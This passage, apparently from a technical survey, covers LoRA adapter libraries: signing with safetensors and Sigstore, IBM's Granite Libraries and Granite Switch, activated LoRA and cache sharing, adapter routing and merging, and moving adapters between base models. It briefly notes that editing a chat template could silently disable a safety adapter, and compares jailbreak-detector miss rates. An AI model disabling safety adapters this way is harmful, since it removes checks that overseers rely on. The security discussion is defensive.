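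*Granite switch 4.0 350m cti*, a small community model, has a stricter contract. Its adapter takes a description of a hacker's behaviour and returns the matching code from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The contract allows only a T followed by four digits, with an optional three-digit suffix, and limits the output to 16 tokens. The adapter returned exactly the right code for 290 of 300 test passages. The other ten answers could satisfy the contract and still name the wrong technique.

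Existing records cover only part of the table. A sample in AMD's *LoRA Adapters* documentation gives an adapter's parent model, storage address and rank, but no hash, scaling factor or test results. Licence terms can also include requests about naming. In its *Naming guidance* for the Granite models, which have an Apache 2.0 licence, IBM asks developers to put their organisation's name before "Granite" in a derivative's name.

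The field for bad combinations can list only known conflicts, such as the drop in HumanEval score that Aharon and colleagues measured when they added four adapters at full strength. If a publisher leaves out the base model and teacher, investigators may have to infer them from the module's weights or behaviour.

### File formats and signatures

Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects and for years the usual container for PyTorch weights, can include code that runs when the file is opened. A malicious adapter could therefore attack a machine before the model processes any input. Safetensors avoids this by storing only numbers and a header with the name, type and shape of each matrix, though the weights may still make the model misbehave.

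A signature lets users check who published a package and whether anyone has changed it since. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of an open-source library that signs a model's whole directory. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), publishers can sign with certificates, bare keys or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login identity. Google recommends Sigstore as the default because Sigstore's public records stop an attacker from showing different versions of a model to different users. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes building the library into training software, so that saving a model signs it automatically.

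NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with its certificate. It also recommends checking the signing tool's hash before installing the tool, since a counterfeit could mark any model as valid.

The adapters in IBM's *Granite Core Library* are an example of signed packages. Each adapter's folder contains its weights in safetensors format, a configuration file and an `io.yaml` file for its inputs and outputs, all covered by one signature. To verify the signature, users enter the identity they expect to have signed the files, because an attacker could alter a copy and add their own valid signature. Users should get the expected identity from a source other than the package.

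IBM's *Signature verification* instructions require that no files have been added, removed or changed, and still describe model signing as experimental. An adapter's signature doesn't cover the copy of the base model on the user's machine, so one of the signed files should include the base model's hash.

### Granite Libraries and Granite Switch

IBM's Granite Libraries, which the company released in 2026, are collections of *adapter functions*. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* defines an adapter function as a small adapter with a defined input and output that performs one task. There are three libraries:

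- The **RAG Library** supports retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. Its adapters rewrite search queries, judge whether the documents can answer the question, detect unsupported claims and generate citations.
- The **Core Library** checks whether a response meets stated requirements, estimates how certain the model is and identifies which parts of the context influenced the answer.
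- The **Guardian Library** checks safety, factual accuracy and compliance with policies.

Mellea, IBM's open-source programming library, inserts the tags that activate an adapter, enforces its output format and presents it to the developer as a Python function. IBM Research describes the result as reliable and deterministic, which is fair for the format, but a function restricted to "yes" or "no" can still give the wrong answer.

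The requirement checker is the clearest example of what an adapter function can add. It takes a response and a list of constraints, such as a word limit, and checks whether the response satisfies them. IBM reports that its Granite 4.1 3B model did this with 51% balanced accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, when prompted, and with 84% when using the adapter.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of satisfactory responses that the checker accepts and the share of unsatisfactory ones that it rejects. A checker that always answered "yes" would score 50%, so the prompted model was almost useless as a checker and the adapter made a large difference. IBM Research also claims that such adapters let small models match large general ones on narrow tasks, but gives no figures for that comparison.

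A public demonstration, *Granite Switch 4.1 8B*, uses the checker to decide whether the model should write another draft. How well this works depends on how many drafts are good as well as on the checker's accuracy. If the checker correctly classifies 84% of good drafts and 84% of bad ones, and half of all drafts are good, 84% of accepted drafts will be good. With the same checker but harder requirements, if only a fifth of drafts are good, it correctly accepts 0.2 × 0.84 = 16.8% of all drafts and wrongly accepts 0.8 × 0.16 = 12.8%. Only 57% of accepted drafts then meet the requirements, and retries don't improve that share if the drafts are independent.

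IBM's *Granite Switch* combines a base model with its adapters in one deployable model. A developer names the base model and the adapter libraries in a single command, and the software embeds the compatible adapters without further training. It also adds a layer that uses attention to keep track of the active adapter. A *control token* in the prompt selects which adapter the layer switches on. Without a control token, the base model runs unmodified, according to the model card for *granite switch 4.0 350m demo*.

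The files listed for an earlier preview, *granite switch 3b prev*, include the weights, an index of adapters and control tokens, each adapter's original contract and a chat template that contains the activation logic. Signing only the weights would leave a serious security gap, because someone could disable a safety adapter without changing its weights by editing the template so that it never inserts the adapter's token.

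The application usually decides when to activate an adapter, but a model can also switch its own adapters. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) tested this with two adapters on synthetic tasks, where the model's choices sometimes worked better than a fixed rule based on file extensions.

An adapter function can keep the same interface when the base model changes, but its weights cannot simply be reused with the new model. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics* (2025), IBM's forerunner to these libraries, appeared in April with adapters for Granite 3.2. By June, its second version had adapters trained on Granite 3.3. The Core Library also provides separate adapters for each of four base models.

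### Why switching adapters is slow

In every attention layer of a language model, each token gets a *key*, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a *value*, which holds the information they take from it. If x is the token's list of activations, its key is W_K x and its value is W_V x. Later tokens cannot change either result, so the model stores both in the *KV cache* and reuses them instead of processing the whole conversation again for each new token.

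An ordinary LoRA adapter may replace W_K with W_K + Δ_K. The key for the same token then becomes W_K x + Δ_K x, which no longer matches the stored key. Even if the adapter leaves W_K and W_V unchanged, a change anywhere in one layer alters the x that reaches the next, so the stored keys and values there no longer match. The model therefore has to reprocess the entire conversation for each adapter before it can generate the first token with that adapter.

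*Activated LoRA* avoids this by applying the correction only from a short invocation sequence onwards. Everything before that sequence has the same keys and values as in the base model, so the adapter can use the existing cache. The base model can also reuse context that an activated adapter processed first, and several adapters can share one cache. The exception is an adapter's own output, which the base model has to process itself before continuing, but a checker's verdict is usually short.

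Suppose that the cache holds 10,000 tokens and the adapter has to process 100 new ones. Greenewald and colleagues give formulas for how the attention cost grows:

Activated LoRA: T_cache × T_new = 10,000 × 100 = 1 million

Ordinary LoRA: (T_cache + T_new)² = 10,100² ≈ 102 million

These are orders of growth rather than operation counts. They omit constant factors and the work outside attention, so they do not imply a 102-fold speedup.

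Greenewald and colleagues measured the difference in speed on seven models with up to 14 billion parameters, using adapters that wrote 16 tokens about the base model's answer. Activated adapters were 2 to 7 times faster with 250-token prompts, and the largest speedup on long prompts was 35-fold. Li, Greenewald and colleagues then built cache sharing into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models (*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, 2025). With 65,000-token prompts, the first token arrived over 100 times sooner and the whole adapter request finished up to 58 times faster. The 58-fold figure includes time in the queue but not the time the base model had spent on its answer.

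With prompts of 1,024 tokens, 84% of cache lookups succeeded for activated LoRA and none for ordinary LoRA. The advantage shrank when too many long requests arrived at once, because the server overwrote cache entries before it could reuse them. The engine identifies an activated adapter by an "invocation tokens" field in its configuration file. If a publisher omitted that field, the engine would presumably treat the adapter as an ordinary one and apply it to the whole prompt, which is not how it was trained.

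The disadvantage of activated LoRA is that the adapter cannot change how the model represents the earlier text. An ordinary adapter can adjust that text's keys and values to highlight what its task needs, while an activated one must use the ones the base model computed. Greenewald and colleagues found that activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank as a result.

In a comparison of ordinary and activated LoRA on seven tasks and four models, ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 percentage points higher on average. Some of the individual differences were much larger. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on a Hindi task was 86.11% for ordinary LoRA and 35.19% for activated LoRA, while on a Bengali hate-speech task activated LoRA led by 85.02% to 70.04%. The datasets were small and the results noisy, so the average is little help to a developer with one particular task.

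Small differences can also matter for safety checks. *Jailbreaks* are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In a test of adapters that detect them, the activated version missed 13.7% and the ordinary one 10.2%. The activated version therefore missed about a third more jailbreaks, though Greenewald and colleagues call this very little difference.

### Sharing caches between ordinary adapters

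Many existing adapters were not made for cache sharing, and retraining all of them would be expensive. Rajput tested what happens when one of these adapters uses the base model's cache without retraining. In the most extreme version of the test, the adapter processed only the last token of the prompt and then wrote the answer.

With a Qwen3-1.7B base model and 8,192 tokens of context, the time to the first token fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds, excluding the 417 milliseconds the base model needs to build the cache. If the cache has not been built yet, a single adapter therefore saves only 39 milliseconds. If five adapters use the same context, the total falls from 2,430 to 417 + 5 × 30 = 567 milliseconds.

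The shortcut reduced accuracy somewhat. On GSM8K, the mathematics adapter scored 54.4% with its own cache and 49.8% with the base model's. The loss was 3.0 points with a higher limit on answer length, and a second adapter from another training run lost 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. The base model without an adapter scored 8.4%, although the length limit cut off all its answers. The adapter therefore kept most of its benefit, even though it had processed almost none of the prompt.

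For questions about supplied documents, Rajput found no measurable loss with 700 tokens of context, but scores fell by 6.6 points with 2,048 tokens and 4.5 with 8,192. Cache sharing saves the most time at these longer lengths. On GSM8K, the first token arrived sooner with the shared cache, but the model took longer to finish (3,149 milliseconds, compared with 2,787 without sharing) because its answers were longer. These results come from only one base model and two adapters, so they justify trying cache sharing but not assuming that it is harmless.

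Other systems change the adapters or the cache to make reuse more exact. *LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. LRAgent and ForkKV split the cache into a part that all adapters share and a part specific to each, while ICaRus and PrefillShare constrain training so that the cache stays reusable.

*LiveLoRA* updates one adapter during a conversation. It restricts the adapter to the model's last block of layers, so an update cannot change the activations x that enter that block. For keys and values, it also fixes the LoRA matrix A and stores the base model's result W₀x and the product Ax. When B changes, the system only has to multiply the new B by the stored Ax, scale the result and add it to W₀x.

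With 32 conversations of about 8,000 tokens each, this made updates about 69 times faster than processing the conversations again. The saving in total time can be much smaller. In a separate test with one conversation, Huang and colleagues measured a saving of 16% with an update every 32 tokens and 4% with one every 128. They did not test whether adapters with these restrictions learn tasks as well as ordinary ones.

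### Storing and serving many adapters

The simplest argument for adapters is that they save storage. Hu and colleagues reported an adapter size of 35 megabytes for GPT-3, and 1,000 adapters of that size take up 35 gigabytes. A full model with 1.7 billion parameters takes up 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, so 1,000 fine-tuned copies take up 3.4 terabytes. The adapters also need one copy of the base model, which brings their total to 38.4 gigabytes, about a ninetieth of the space the full copies need.

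A server does not need to keep all 1,000 adapters in the memory of its accelerator, the chip that runs the model. According to *LARA* (2026), S-LoRA moves adapters between main memory and the accelerator as requests arrive. At 25 gigabytes per second, loading a 35-megabyte adapter takes about 1.4 milliseconds. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* documentation describes a controller that loads and unloads adapters across a group of machines and sends their locations to other services.

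This arrangement suits a provider with many customers, each of whom may upload or replace an adapter at any time. Granite Switch is more convenient for a fixed set of functions that one application uses together, since everything arrives as one tested model. But the developer has to compose that model again to replace a single adapter.

On a running server, a conversation's cache can take up far more memory than an adapter. Rajput's cache for 8,192 tokens occupied 940 megabytes, about as much as 27 adapters of 35 megabytes each. Ten ordinary adapters that each keep their own cache for that conversation need 9.4 gigabytes. Activated adapters can avoid most of this memory use, but only if the server keeps one physical copy of the cache. In Rajput's implementation, each adapter received its own copy of the shared values, and peak memory for two adapters fell by only 12%.

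## Choosing and combining modules

A server that can load any of 1,000 adapters in milliseconds still needs a rule for choosing which to load. A developer with ten adapters can write that rule by hand, but public collections are too large for this. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) counted over 2,300 adapters for one base model, Llama-2-7B, on the public hub Hugging Face.

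An automatic router can choose adapters based on a written description of each one, stored examples of the tasks, or how each adapter responds to the input. If no single adapter fits the request, the system also has to combine several, and a poor method of combining them can give bad results even when the router has chosen well.

### Choosing by written description

*Adaptive Minds* asks the base model to pick an adapter from a list of descriptions. With 30 adapters, the model made an acceptable choice for 59 of 60 test queries, compared with 19 for keyword matching. The researchers selected the queries by hand and accepted any of several overlapping adapters, so a mathematics question could go to any of three mathematics adapters. This is decent evidence that a model can tell medicine from mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it can find the best of three similar adapters, whose descriptions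 may be nearly the same.

*JevSoup* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model called Jev, which returns a probability for each adapter instead of writing out a name. The system then combines the two most probable adapters. The library held one adapter for each of 14 multiple-choice tasks, and the test had 19,477 questions. The table gives the results for the base model Qwen3-4B.

| Adapters used | Accuracy, averaged over tasks |
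|---|---|
| None | 64.05% |
| Two at random | 72.43% |
| Jev's first choice alone | 73.24% |
| Jev's first two choices, equal weights | 74.64% |
| The same two, with their overlap removed (JevSoup) | 75.30% |

Two randomly chosen adapters provide 8.4 of the 11.25 points that JevSoup gains over the base model. A random pair includes the adapter for the question's task only one time in seven, so most of the gain cannot come from selecting that adapter. Perhaps nearly all the adapters help the model answer multiple-choice questions. Careful selection and combination add about three points. JevSoup beats a two-adapter version of *Adaptive Minds* by 1.19 points on this model, but by only 0.21 on Qwen3-8B.

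### Choosing by stored examples

A router can also compare a request with examples of what each adapter is for. LoRARetriever, a method from 2024, takes these examples from the adapters' training data, which publishers often withhold. Dhasade and colleagues avoid this requirement in a system called LORAUTER, which works as follows:

1. Collect a set of tasks, each with up to 200 labelled examples from public data.
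2. Find the best adapter for each task by testing. To save time, test every adapter on a few examples, drop the weaker ones and test the survivors on more. This needed less than half the computation of testing all adapters equally.
3. Turn a sample of each task's examples into embeddings and store their average.
4. When a request arrives, compute its embedding and find the three most similar tasks. Run their adapters together, with more weight on the adapters for closer tasks.

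The work per request depends on the number of tasks, so a library can grow without slowing the router down.

Dhasade and colleagues tested LORAUTER on 48 language tasks, each with its own adapter. They divided every score by the score of the adapter trained for that task. With all 48 adapters available, LORAUTER reached 101.2% on Llama-2-7B. When they withheld the task's own adapter and examples, it reached 88.4%, compared with 83.2% for LoRARetriever. Using only the best match instead of the best three lowered LORAUTER's score from 88.4% to 81.8%, so combining adapters helps most when the library has no exact match.

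LORAUTER still reached 85.7% when the 48 adapters were replaced with 1,567 public ones of unknown quality. That is impressive for a library the system had no prior information about. However, the main comparison includes neither the plain base model nor random adapters, so it doesn't address the question raised by the JevSoup result of how much of the 85.7% almost any adapter would have provided.

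### Choosing by the adapter's response

Ostapenko and colleagues introduced Arrow in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (2024), and later methods still use it as a baseline. Arrow needs only the adapters' weights. It applies the singular value decomposition to each adapter's weight change and stores v, the input direction of the strongest piece. For a token with activations x, the adapter's score is

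score = |v·x|

and the adapters with the highest scores handle the token. Suppose a mathematics adapter has v = (1, 0) and a poetry adapter has v = (0, 1). A token with activations (0.5, 2) gives them scores of 0.5 and 2, so the poetry adapter wins. Arrow ignores the sign because v and −v describe the same piece. It repeats the comparison for every token at every layer, which becomes expensive in a large library.

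Arrow assumes that an adapter responds most strongly to the kind of input it trained on, but the evidence for this is not encouraging. In Wang and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B, Arrow scored 72.65%, about the same as two random adapters. The test is slightly unfair to Arrow because their version of it combined the adapters by averaging their LoRA factors, which distorts them.

*LoRAWeaver* selects adapters by the direction of their response rather than its strength, because a strong response may only mean that an adapter has large weights. For each adapter, the system stores the average direction in which the adapter pushes activations on examples from its own training data. It then passes the new request through every adapter and picks those whose push is closest to their stored direction, measured by cosine similarity. For example, suppose adapter A responds with (10, 0) and has a stored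 direction of (0, 1), while adapter B responds with (0.3, 0.4) and has a stored direction of (0.6, 0.8). The similarity is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the system picks B despite its weaker response.

On the same 48 tasks, *LoRAWeaver* averaged 50.2 with Llama-2-7B, against 52.1 for LoRARetriever and 58.2 for each task's own adapter. That adapter was in the library, so the router must often have failed to select it or mixed it with others. When the task's own adapter was withheld, *LoRAWeaver* scored 47.7 against LoRARetriever's 46.0, and 54.5 against 47.0 on the 13-billion-parameter model. However, *LoRAWeaver* needs training examples for each adapter, which most public adapters lack. Reading an adapter's purpose from its weights would avoid this need, but that is a separate problem.

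Developers with some data can train the router instead. *LoRA-Mixer* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) places a small router at the attention layers' weight matrices and trains it to choose among adapters for each token. The adapters can be ready-made and stay frozen. The paper reports gains of 2.90% to 3.95% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. The training penalty needs care in any reimplementation, because the paper describes it as making the router more decisive but gives a formula that rewards more even choices.

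### Adding weight changes, and how they interfere

The simplest way to combine adapters is to add their weight changes to the base model, each multiplied by a chosen strength. Problems arise when two adapters change the same weights in opposite directions. For example, if adapter A changes three weights by (0.4, −0.2, 0) and adapter B changes them by (−0.3, 0.1, 0.5), they conflict on the first two weights.

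| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter A | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Adapter B | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| TIES, without trimming | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sum after removing B's overlap with A | 0.38 | −0.24 | 0.5 |

The sum cancels three quarters of A's change to the first weight and half of its change to the second. Averaging causes the same cancellation and also halves what remains.

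TIES (Yadav et al., 2023) tries to prevent this cancellation. It trims each adapter's smallest changes, then picks the sign with the larger total for each weight and averages only the changes that have that sign. In the example, the positive total is larger for the first weight (0.4 to 0.3) and the negative total is larger for the second (0.2 to 0.1), so the result keeps all of A but drops two of B's three changes. If B's skill depended on those two, TIES has removed it, even though B's largest change survives.

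JevSoup removes a different kind of overlap. It leaves the first adapter intact and subtracts from the second whatever responds to the same input directions. For adapter B, the calculation is

B − (A·B / A·A) × A = B + 0.7A = (−0.02, −0.04, 0.5)

since A·B = −0.14 and A·A = 0.20. Adding A gives the last row of the table. On an input that points in A's direction, the sum now produces exactly the output that A alone would produce. B pays for this, because its own response in that direction has disappeared. JevSoup then halves the sum, so each adapter works at half strength. On Qwen3-4B the subtraction was worth 0.66 points.

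Interference in the weights matters only if the inputs use those weights. With the plain sum, a request that activates only the third input gets B's full change of 0.5, since A doesn't change that weight. Two adapters can therefore look compatible on one set of prompts and conflict on another. The distance between models also matters, as BAR's failed dense merges showed.

#### Averaging the factors gives the wrong answer

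A LoRA adapter stores its change as a product BA, so averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately does not generally give the average of the changes. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, let B₁ = 1, A₁ = 2, B₂ = 3 and A₂ = 1. The two changes are 2 and 3, and their average is 2.5. Averaging separately gives a B of 2 and an A of 1.5, whose product is 3.

The error comes from cross terms:

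(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂)/4 = (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)/4 = (2 + 3 + 1 + 6)/4 = 3

The last two products pair one adapter's input side with the other's output side, a combination that nobody trained. The result also depends on which factors happen to be stored for each adapter. The factors −1 and −2 describe the same adapter as 1 and 2, since both pairs multiply to 2, but averaging the pairs factor by factor gives 0 × 0 = 0 instead of 2.

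The correct method is to multiply each pair first and then average the products. To keep the small file format, a developer can multiply each B by its adapter's strength and factor α/r, then put B₁ and B₂ side by side and stack A₁ on top of A₂. This combines two rank-8 adapters exactly into one rank-16 adapter.

### Mixing outputs

Instead of merging weights, the system can run each adapter separately at every layer and add up the weighted results. Dhasade and colleagues prefer this and cite earlier findings that it performs better. As *LoRAWeaver* points out, however, the two methods are mathematically the same when the strengths are fixed:

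w₁(ΔW₁x) + w₂(ΔW₂x) = (w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂)x

Any difference in quality must therefore come from something else, such as averaged factors, a rule like TIES, or strengths that change with the input. The real advantage of mixing outputs is that the strengths can change with the input. A server can apply the law adapter at 90% strength to a legal question and not at all to the next request, without building a new model each time. However, every active adapter adds computation.

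### Learning the strengths

The strengths can make a large difference. In *Beyond Adapter Retrieval*, Jin, Shu and colleagues combined adapters for SAM, a model that outlines objects in images, to mark organs in medical scans. For each of ten test datasets, they retrieved adapters that had each been trained on a different one of the other datasets, and compared several ways of setting the strengths. Equal strengths gave an average Dice score (a measure of overlap with the correct outline) of 59.8%, and strengths based on similarity gave 72.2%. Their own method reached 82.1%, compared with 90.7% for an adapter trained on the test dataset's own domain.

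Their method averages the features of each dataset's images into one list of numbers, then looks for strengths that rebuild the new dataset's list from the old ones. The strengths must add up to one, and a penalty applies to the sum of their absolute sizes. The penalty discourages subtracting adapters, because any set of positive strengths gets a penalty of one, while strengths of (−1, 1, 1) get three. Without the penalty, the average fell to 70.0%, and the score on one abdominal dataset fell from 64.5% to 2.5%.

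If labelled examples are available, the system can tune the strengths directly. LoraHub (Huang et al., 2023) picks adapters at random and gives each one a single strength. It tries different strengths on a few examples of the new task and keeps those that work, without computing gradients. According to the formula given by Dhasade and colleagues, LoraHub also sums the B and A factors separately, so it includes the cross terms. Tuning may compensate for some of the damage these terms cause.

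Tuning requires labelled examples, which a developer could instead use to train a new adapter. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, on 62 tasks with 958 public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each task had 100 examples, and most methods combined 30 adapters.

| Method | Public adapters only | Public adapters plus the new one |
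|---|---|---|
| TIES | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Arrow | 47.1% | 61.3% |
| Simple average | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| LoraHub | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| AdaMerging, with a strength for each matrix | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| The researchers' own method | 65.2% | 67.5% |

The base model scored 46.7%, and a new adapter trained on the 100 examples scored 65.7% alone. Tuned strengths clearly beat fixed ones, and separate strengths for each matrix beat LoraHub's single number. But methods in the table beat the new adapter only when they could include it among the modules they combined. TIES did no better than the base model. Liu and colleagues suspect that it suits full fine-tuning better than LoRA, and they found it very sensitive to its settings.

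### Calling adapters one after another

*Adaptive Minds* can also keep the adapters separate. The base model sends a sub-question to one adapter. Depending on the answer, it then calls another adapter or an outside tool such as a search engine, or writes the final answer itself. The adapters exchange only text, so their weight changes cannot interfere, and a developer can read the intermediate answers to see which adapter made a mistake.

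The system decides how much effort to spend on a query by measuring the base model's uncertainty, as entropy, over the first 16 tokens of its answer. Entropy is about 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens and 1.61 for an even choice among five. Below 0.8, the system sends the query to one adapter. Between 0.8 and 1.5, it starts with one adapter and can add more, and above 1.5 it plans several steps. The researchers chose these limits using their own queries, so another application would probably need different ones.

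The specialist adapters raised scores by 4.6 to 84.0 points across nine kinds of task. The router scored within five points of the right specialist wherever the question's wording revealed its subject. Calling specialists in sequence takes longer than running one merged model, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| A few compatible adapters, always needed together | Add the weight changes once |
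| Varied requests, some between two subjects | Mix outputs, with strengths for each request |
| One new task with some labelled examples | Train a new adapter first, then test whether tuned merging improves it |
| A problem with separate steps | Call adapters one after another |
| One adapter clearly fits | Use it alone |

### Does combining modules create new abilities?

A library would be far more valuable if two modules could together solve problems that neither could solve alone. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?*, tested whether methods that need no new data, such as averaging and Arrow, make this possible. They conclude that these methods often fail to combine knowledge from separate training sets, especially when the base model's original training covered little of the subject. Reuse can succeed when the training sets share a solution template, such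 as a pattern of reasoning or a reusable piece of code.

#### Why two facts do not add up

Part of the argument is mathematical, and the same researchers had set it out in an earlier preprint (Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*). They analyse a very simple transformer with one layer. To change a single fact, the smallest suitable update to its output matrix is

ΔW = (new answer − old answer) × kᵀ/‖k‖²

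where k is the pattern of activations that the question produces. The original question triggers the full correction. Another question triggers it in proportion to how much its activations overlap with k.

Suppose one adapter stores that Zint's spouse is Frosk, and another that Frosk lives in Narik. A user asks where Zint's spouse lives. The question shares "Zint" and "spouse" with the first fact and "lives" with the second, so it partly triggers both. If the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.3, the model adds 0.6 of "Frosk" and 0.3 of "Narik", and answers "Frosk", the spouse's name, instead of "Narik".

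Changing the strengths doesn't solve the problem. If the second adapter stores the homes of 100 people, the question raises the scores of all 100 places about equally, because it contains "lives" but none of the people's names. To pick out Narik, the model would have to find "Frosk" first and then use it as the input for the second lookup, and adding the adapters doesn't include that step.

A real model has many layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the proof does not settle what happens in practice. Chen and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They trained one adapter on who was married to whom and the other on where people lived. In the version below, the names and cities were real but the facts were false, so the models could not have known them already. They asked the models to reason step by step and used Arrow to choose between the adapters.

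| Added to the adapters' own facts | Correct answers across the six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–8.8% |
| Other people's facts and worked two-step solutions, in both adapters | 73.5–95.1% |
| The same, but with answers only and no written reasoning | 1–11.8% |
| Facts and worked solutions in the marriage adapter only | 8.8–12.7% |
| Facts and worked solutions in the residence adapter only | 10.8–35.3% |
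| Facts and worked solutions for other pairs of relations, in both | 43.1–92.2% |

The added examples used invented people and places, so they did not contain the answers to the test questions. They taught the procedure of finding the spouse, writing down the name and then looking up the home. Both adapters needed to learn this procedure. The familiarity of the names also mattered, since the method worked much less well when the test used invented names and the added examples used real ones.

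Chen and colleagues interpret this as shallow pattern matching more than logical integration. That describes the failures well but seems to understate the successes. In the best condition, the models got up to 95.1% of answers right, and each correct answer required one fact from each adapter. Even worked solutions about other relations, such as where someone's spouse studied, were often enough for the models to combine the facts. The models did combine the adapters' knowledge once both adapters used it in the same way. This is still a problem for anyone who hopes to combine adapters made by strangers, who are unlikely to have trained them on the same template.

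#### Harder mathematics problems

The preprint's second test is closer to practical use. One adapter learned school mathematics problems and another learned versions with an extra clause. The researchers combined the two and tested them on problems with two extra clauses. Averaging the adapters raised a small general model's score from 5% to 10%, but lowered the score of a model specialised in mathematics from 68% to 34%. Arrow lowered the specialised model's score to 27%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the adapters, which had learned to reason in ordinary language, suppressed this model's tendency to calculate with code.

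They then retrained the adapters on solutions with reusable code. The best combination for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 20%, compared with 18% without adapters, and the other three scored 13% or 14%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, every combination scored below the base model. These results barely support the idea that shared code works as a bridge. The 2026 paper also includes tests on programming and on history and geography, and its conclusion in favour of shared templates covers those too.

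#### Comparing this with the positive results

Liu and colleagues' best merge scored 67.5%, compared with 65.7% for the new adapter alone. To test whether the public adapters contributed knowledge, they replaced only those adapters' numbers with random ones, and the merge still scored 67.2%. Most of the small gain therefore seems to come from the merging procedure, which may keep the new adapter from fitting its 100 examples too closely. Standard methods of preventing this, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, reached at most 65.9%.

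Some public adapters did improve the base model on particular tasks. When the pool contained no new adapter, picking adapters by their test scores also worked better than picking at random. Liu and colleagues then built a more favorable library from adapters they had trained themselves on the 62 tasks. Merging related adapters from this library worked consistently better than merging public ones. The advantage shrank as they removed the most relevant adapters, until the rest did about as well as random numbers.

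This explains much of the apparent conflict between studies. They tested different things:

| Work | What the library contained | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | An adapter for every test task | Finding and blending known skills |
| Dhasade and colleagues | Adapters for related language tasks, or a large public pool | Transfer to similar tasks, without a comparison to a newly trained adapter |
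| Jin and colleagues | Adapters for similar medical scans | Transfer between datasets within one kind of task |
| Liu and colleagues | Public adapters, mostly unrelated to the task | Little benefit beyond training a new adapter |
| Chen and colleagues | Adapters that each held part of the answer | New combinations mainly where the adapters share a template |

*LoRA Soups*, a 2024 paper by Prabhakar and colleagues, provides the most direct positive evidence on combining skills. It combined adapters using learned strengths, which required examples of the target task, and improved results on GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues point out that GSM-Hard mostly puts larger or different numbers into familiar questions, while their own test changed the structure of the problems. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a library handles tasks that fall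 between its known tasks much better than tasks that lie beyond them.

### Recognising and diagnosing a bad combination

Several signs suggest that a combination has gone wrong:

- The combined model does worse than a single adapter on that adapter's own task, or worse than the base model.
- The score on an unrelated task falls.
- The answer stops at an intermediate result, such as the spouse's name instead of her home.
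- A small change in strength, or the removal of one adapter, changes the scores a lot.
- Adapters filled with random numbers produce the same gain.

None of these signs would reveal that two harmless adapters have become unsafe together, which needs its own tests. For poor performance, it makes sense to start with the cheapest explanations:

1. **Test every adapter alone.** If one fails on its own task, check its base model, scaling factor and prompt format before looking at the combination.
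2. **Choose the adapter by hand.** If the right adapter solves the problem when the router does not interfere, the fault lies in the selection.
3. **Check the arithmetic.** With fixed strengths and plain addition, a merged model should match one that runs the adapters separately and adds their outputs, apart from rounding. A larger difference points to averaged factors or a missing scaling factor.
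4. **Add the adapters one at a time, at low strength.** If the score drops when a particular adapter joins, that adapter probably conflicts with the others. The developer can then lower its strength, remove the overlap or call it separately.
5. **Supply the intermediate answer.** Tell the model that Zint's spouse is Frosk and ask where Frosk lives. If it now answers correctly, the adapters hold the facts but the model cannot connect them. Sequential calls or shared worked examples may help.
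6. **Run the two controls.** Replace the borrowed adapters with random numbers, and separately train a new adapter on whatever examples were used for tuning. If either does as well as the combination, the borrowed adapters add nothing on this task.

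## Moving a module to another base model

Methods for combining modules assume that all the modules fit the same base model, but base models change often. Apple's on-device language model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, according to *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026). Retraining a whole library after each change takes a lot of compute. *ReLoRA* calculates that a provider with 2,000 adapters needs 8,000 GPU-hours per update if each adapter takes four hours on one GPU. Sometimes retraining is impossible because the training data no longer exists.

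### Why a module fits one base model

The numbers in a module apply to specific positions in the base model's activations. As with the robot policies that Jian and colleagues stitched together, ordinary training doesn't fix what each position represents. Suppose two models score restaurant reviews. In model 1, the first activation measures praise for the food and the second measures complaints about the price. The next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results. Model 2 behaves identically, but the two activations and their weights are swapped. A developer trains a module on model 1 to give more weight to the food, and the module's file stores the change to the weights as (1, 0).

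| | Activations for one review | Weights | Score | Weights with module | Score with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | 5 | (3, −1) | 8 |
| Model 2 | (1, 3) | (−1, 2) | 5 | (0, 2) | 6 |
| Model 2, with the module's axes swapped | (1, 3) | (−1, 2) | 5 | (−1, 3) | 8 |

In model 2, the module cancels the penalty for high prices and leaves the weight on food unchanged. The score rises, so a quick test might miss the mistake.

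Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, gives the general version. If Q is any rotation or reflection, a network can store hQ instead of its activations h, provided that the next layer's weights W become QᵀW:

(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

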